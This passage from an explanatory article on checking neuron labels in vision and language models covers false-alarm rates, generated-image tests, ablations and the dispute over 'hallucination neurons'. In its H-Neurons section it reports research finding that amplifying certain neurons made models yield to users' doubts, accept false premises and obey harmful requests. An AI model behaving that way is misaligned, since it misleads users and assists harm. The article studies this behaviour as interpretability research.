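Oikarinen and colleagues also checked the scores on neurons with a known function, such as the output neurons of a classifier. They measured how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation reached 0.88 and IoU 0.81, compared with 0.67 for the share of activating inputs that contain the concept and 0.66 for correlation on the mixture of top and random inputs. Training forces output neurons to match their labels, so the results for hidden neurons may be less clear.

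Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity and IoU, for example, both pass, but cosine similarity is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation, and we can't use IoU to find out what moderate activations mean.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) applies the same idea with human raters, who marked whether a concept was present in 90 images per neuron, including images that didn't strongly activate it. The study compared five labelling methods on 100 random neurons from each of two vision models. The most successful method was the only one designed to explain the whole range of activations. The others tended to produce labels that were too specific and didn't describe the lower activations. All the ratings cost $720, so this kind of check is affordable for a few important neurons.

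### False alarms and rival labels

Someone who infers from an active neuron that an image contains a lamp needs to know how often the neuron is active when there is no lamp. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) measured this for the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a scene classifier, using Google Images results for each label. Neuron 43 had the label "central reservation", the strip between the two directions of a road. It was active on 95.5% of the images of central reservations, but also on 85.0% of the other images.

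A stricter threshold excludes more of the other images. Only 19.7% of them activated neuron 43 above 40% of its maximum, and 2.9% above 60%. Combining neurons also excludes more of them. Neuron 22, one of several labelled "skyscraper", was active on 99.4% of skyscraper images and 54.9% of others. Requiring neurons 22, 54 and 63 to be active together reduced these figures to 95.4% and 29.1%.

These false-alarm rates measure how often images without the concept activate the neuron, not how often its activations are wrong. Dalal and colleagues report that 12.4% of images without a buffet activated the "buffet" neuron above 20% of its maximum. They conclude that at most about 12.4% of detections at this level are wrong, which does not follow. Suppose that one image in 100 shows a buffet and that every buffet image activates the neuron. Out of 10,000 images, there would be 100 correct detections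 and about 1,225 false ones, so 92% of the detections would be wrong.

The rates also depend on the dataset. At the 40% threshold, the false-alarm rate for "central reservation" was 14.9% on a second image collection, somewhat lower than on Google Images. For "crosswalk", it rose from 1.5% to 9.8%.

Another check is to generate new images from the label. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave each label to an image generator and counted how many of the resulting pictures activated the neuron more strongly than 99% of the probe images did. One neuron in ResNet-18 had two candidate labels based on its top images. It exceeded this threshold on 98% of the pictures generated from "curly dense coat" but only 26% of the pictures generated from "small round beards", so the researchers rejected the second label.

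Even 26% is far above the 1% of probe images that exceed the level. However, generated pictures often show one large object in the centre, and this alone may activate some neurons. Pictures generated from unrelated labels would be a fairer baseline than the probe images.

On average, pictures generated from Ji and colleagues' labels for ResNet-50 neurons activated the labelled neuron 86% of the time, compared with 58% for an older method, CLIP-Dissect. But their method discards labels that score below the average, which raises the average of the rest. Without that step, the average was 73%, still higher than CLIP-Dissect's 58%. The check also depends on the image generator. For a network trained on satellite images, which look quite different from the generated pictures, the average was 75%.

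Pictures generated from a label can't show that the label is too narrow. If a neuron responds to all curly coats, pictures of poodles will activate it every time, and "poodle" will look like a perfect label. Oikarinen and colleagues make this point about tests with generated inputs in general. It's therefore worth generating pictures for rival labels too. Pictures for "sheep" and "curly hair" test whether the label should be wider, and pictures for "dog with a smooth coat" test whether it should simply be "dog".

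### Changing the neuron

None of these checks establishes whether the network uses the neuron. Ji and colleagues removed a ResNet-50 neuron that responded to cats' eyes, and accuracy fell mainly for kinds of cat. We would expect this if the network used the neuron to recognise cats, but cat categories may also be so easy to confuse that almost any damage affects them most. To tell which, we need to know what happens when we remove other neurons from the same layer.

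In an early test of written explanations, Huang and colleagues intervened on neurons' activations. Suppose a language model correctly completes "The year after 2000 is" and "The year after 2023 is". They record a neuron's activation on the first prompt and insert it while the model processes the second. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

Huang and colleagues repeated this with groups of neurons on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. In most tasks, neurons with high-scoring explanations had about as much effect as random neurons. Neurons with explanations about numbers had more effect than random neurons, but far less than neurons chosen for their correlation with the relevant words. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

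Requiring the answer to change to "2001" is a strict test for one neuron. A neuron that supplies a tenth of the information about the year would fail, because the other nine tenths still indicate 2023. In the first layer, 80% of the effect came from the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations, which is still more than a thousand neurons. Measuring the change in the probability of "2001" would be a more sensitive test.

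The random neurons should also contribute about as much to the layer's output as the labelled one. Setting a nearly inactive neuron to zero changes little, so zeroing a very active neuron will usually have a larger effect than zeroing random ones, whatever its label. We should also measure the effect on tasks that don't involve the concept, to rule out a general loss of performance.

### Hallucination neurons

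A recent dispute about "hallucination neurons" shows why detection, causal effect and uniqueness need separate tests. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for MLP neurons that predict when a language model will give a false answer. They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For every neuron $j$ they measured its share of the layer's output,

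$$\frac{\lVert h^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $h$ is the vector that the MLP layer adds to the residual stream and $h^{(j)}$ is the part that comes from neuron $j$. They then trained a classifier with an L1 penalty, which charges for the sum of the absolute weights and sets most of them to zero. The neurons with positive weights are the H-neurons, which made up less than 0.1% of all neurons in each of six models.

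These neurons did predict false answers. In Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, a classifier based on them was 76.9% accurate on new answers to trivia questions, compared with 62.0% for one based on the same number of random neurons. It also did better than random neurons on biomedical questions and on questions about things that don't exist. The one exception among the other models was Llama 3.1 8B on the questions about non-existent things, where the classifier based on H-neurons was 43.1% accurate, worse than the one based on random neurons.

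Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading information, give in to a user's doubts and obey harmful requests, though not every increase had this effect. They conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that false answers are one result.

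Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, re-examined the claim with Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. Each model has 34 layers of 10,240 MLP neurons, or 348,160 candidate neurons. They repeated the search on three question sets: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions from web users). In the six main runs, the classifier selected between two and nine neurons.

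Cavus and colleagues report that detection was even better than in the original study on two of the three question sets. That comparison mixes two measures, because they subtract 0.5 from an AUC, while Gao and colleagues' gaps are differences in accuracy between H-neurons and random neurons. Classifiers trained on TriviaQA allow a closer comparison:

| Gemma 3 4B, tested on | Accuracy in the original study | Balanced accuracy in the re-examination |
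|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| BioASQ | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 70.7% | 65.3% |

The two studies used different rules for selecting and judging answers, so small differences between their results mean little. Gao and colleagues' basic claim that a tiny share of neurons can predict false answers holds up well, since so few neurons again detected them about as well as in the original study.

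The causal evidence is weaker. Cavus and colleagues changed the selected neurons and measured how often the models answered correctly:

| Change | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Setting the neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 2.4 and 0.9 percentage points. Both drops are statistically significant (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026), and Cavus and colleagues conclude that the effects go beyond those of random neurons. But their significance test compares the changed model with the unchanged one. Accuracy was 1.0 and 2.7 points lower than with random neurons set to zero, and they did not test these differences. In MedGemma, setting random neurons to zero raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size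 of the drop from the selected neurons.

A better test would draw at least 20 random groups and use the Monte Carlo p-value. Until someone does this, I think the fairest summary is that the selected neurons may have a slightly larger effect than random neurons.

It is also odd that accuracy fell both when the neurons were set to zero and when they were doubled. If the neurons caused false answers, setting them to zero should arguably have raised accuracy. Perhaps any disturbance lowers accuracy. The judge may also have counted refusals as wrong, in which case a model that became less willing to guess would lose some lucky correct answers. That would fit the original claim about compliance. Cavus and colleagues didn't repeat the compliance tests, so their small effects don't contradict that claim. They also note that they haven't ruled out general damage to the models.

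### Whether another neuron would do as well

The label "predicts hallucinations" can be true of many neurons at once, not just neuron 4146 in layer 16. An L1 penalty is a poor guide to which of them matters most. Suppose two neurons are almost identical and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 across them. The L1 penalty is 1 if one neuron gets all the weight and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 if each gets half, so tiny differences in the data determine which neuron gets the weight. An L2 penalty, which sums the squared weights, is 1 for a single neuron but 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for an even split, so it spreads the weight.

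Cavus and colleagues ran three checks for this on Gemma 3 4B, using a separate run for TriviaQA that selected ten neurons:

| Questions | Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected one | Average overlap between resampled searches | Selected neurons also at the top with an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
| BioASQ | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 2 of 8 |
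| NQ-Open | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0 of 4 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close substitute outside the selection. Sampling chance is unlikely to explain this, because with 500 answers the largest chance correlation among 348,160 candidates would be only about 0.23. But no control shows how many MLP neurons have such a substitute. If most do, the result describes the model in general rather than these neurons. The measure may also contribute, because dividing every neuron's output by the same layer total can make neurons look correlated. Neither possibility would make the selected neurons unique.

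The overlap in the third column is the number of neurons that both searches select, divided by the number that at least one selects. If each search selects ten neurons, an overlap of 0.47 means that they share about six. Chance would produce far less overlap with so many candidates, but a label isn't very stable if it depends on which answers are in the sample. Resampled datasets also share many of their answers, so the overlap with a completely new dataset could well be lower.

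Searches on different question sets selected different neurons. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Yet a classifier trained on NQ-Open detected false answers on BioASQ with an AUC of 0.81. The information seems to be spread over many neurons, so that different small selections can each capture enough of it to detect false answers. By contrast, the BioASQ classifier had an AUC of 0.97 on its own questions but only about 0.63 to 0.65 on the others, so it probably relied largely on something specific to BioASQ.

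Neuron 4146 in layer 16 is the best candidate for a more general role. It appeared in the TriviaQA and BioASQ selections for Gemma and in the BioASQ selection for MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues haven't yet changed this neuron alone, and they suggest doing so next.

They describe their results as refining the original claim rather than refuting it, which seems right. Gao and colleagues claimed that a small set of neurons predicts false answers and influences compliance, which doesn't require the set to be the only one. But it would be a mistake to treat the H-neurons as the place where hallucination happens.

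### A verdict on one neuron

Neuron 88 is a hypothetical neuron in a 256-neuron layer of a scene classifier. A search on photos of homes labels it "lamp", and its score is higher than the scores from both shuffled labels and random directions. These results support the claim that, on photos of homes, neuron 88 matches "lamp" better than chance and better than arbitrary directions.

We then look at street photos taken at night. The images that activate the neuron most show street lamps, but also headlights and shop signs. The label "lamp" now holds only for indoor photos, and "light source" is a strong alternative.

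To compare the two labels, we label 2,000 new photos drawn from the whole activation range. The neuron's activation has a correlation of 0.31 with "lamp" and 0.58 with "light source in dark surroundings". Lamps that are switched off barely activate the neuron. We therefore change neuron 88's label to "light source in dark surroundings". Because we chose the new label using these photos, we need fresh ones for the next check.

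Of 10,000 fresh photos, 1,000 contain a light source in dark surroundings. Neuron 88 is active on 700 of these and on 180 of the other 9,000. The false-alarm rate is 2%, but 180 of the 880 activations, about 20%, are on photos without such a light source. Generated pictures of candles in dark rooms activate the neuron 81% of the time, compared with 6% for sunlit rooms and 4% for unlit lamps. We can now say that when neuron 88 is active on photos like the 10,000 tested, a light source in dark surroundings is present about four times out of five.

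Next, we replace neuron 88's activation with its average. Accuracy falls by 1.2 percentage points on photos with such light sources and by 0.1 on other photos. We do the same for each of the other 255 neurons, and for three of them, accuracy on the photos with light sources falls by at least 1.2 points. Neuron 88 is therefore among the top four of 256, which gives a p-value of 4/256, or about 0.016. The classifier seems to use neuron 88 when it classifies scenes with light sources, although the effect is small.

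Finally, we check whether other neurons can substitute for neuron 88. Neuron 140 has a correlation of 0.82 with it. When we resample the photos 100 times and search for the best "light source" neuron, neuron 88 ranks first 58 times and neuron 140 ranks first 39 times. Replacing both neurons' activations with their averages lowers accuracy on these photos by 4.0 points, much more than replacing either one alone. Neuron 88 is therefore one of at least two neurons that respond to light sources in dark surroundings and that the classifier uses to recognise such scenes.
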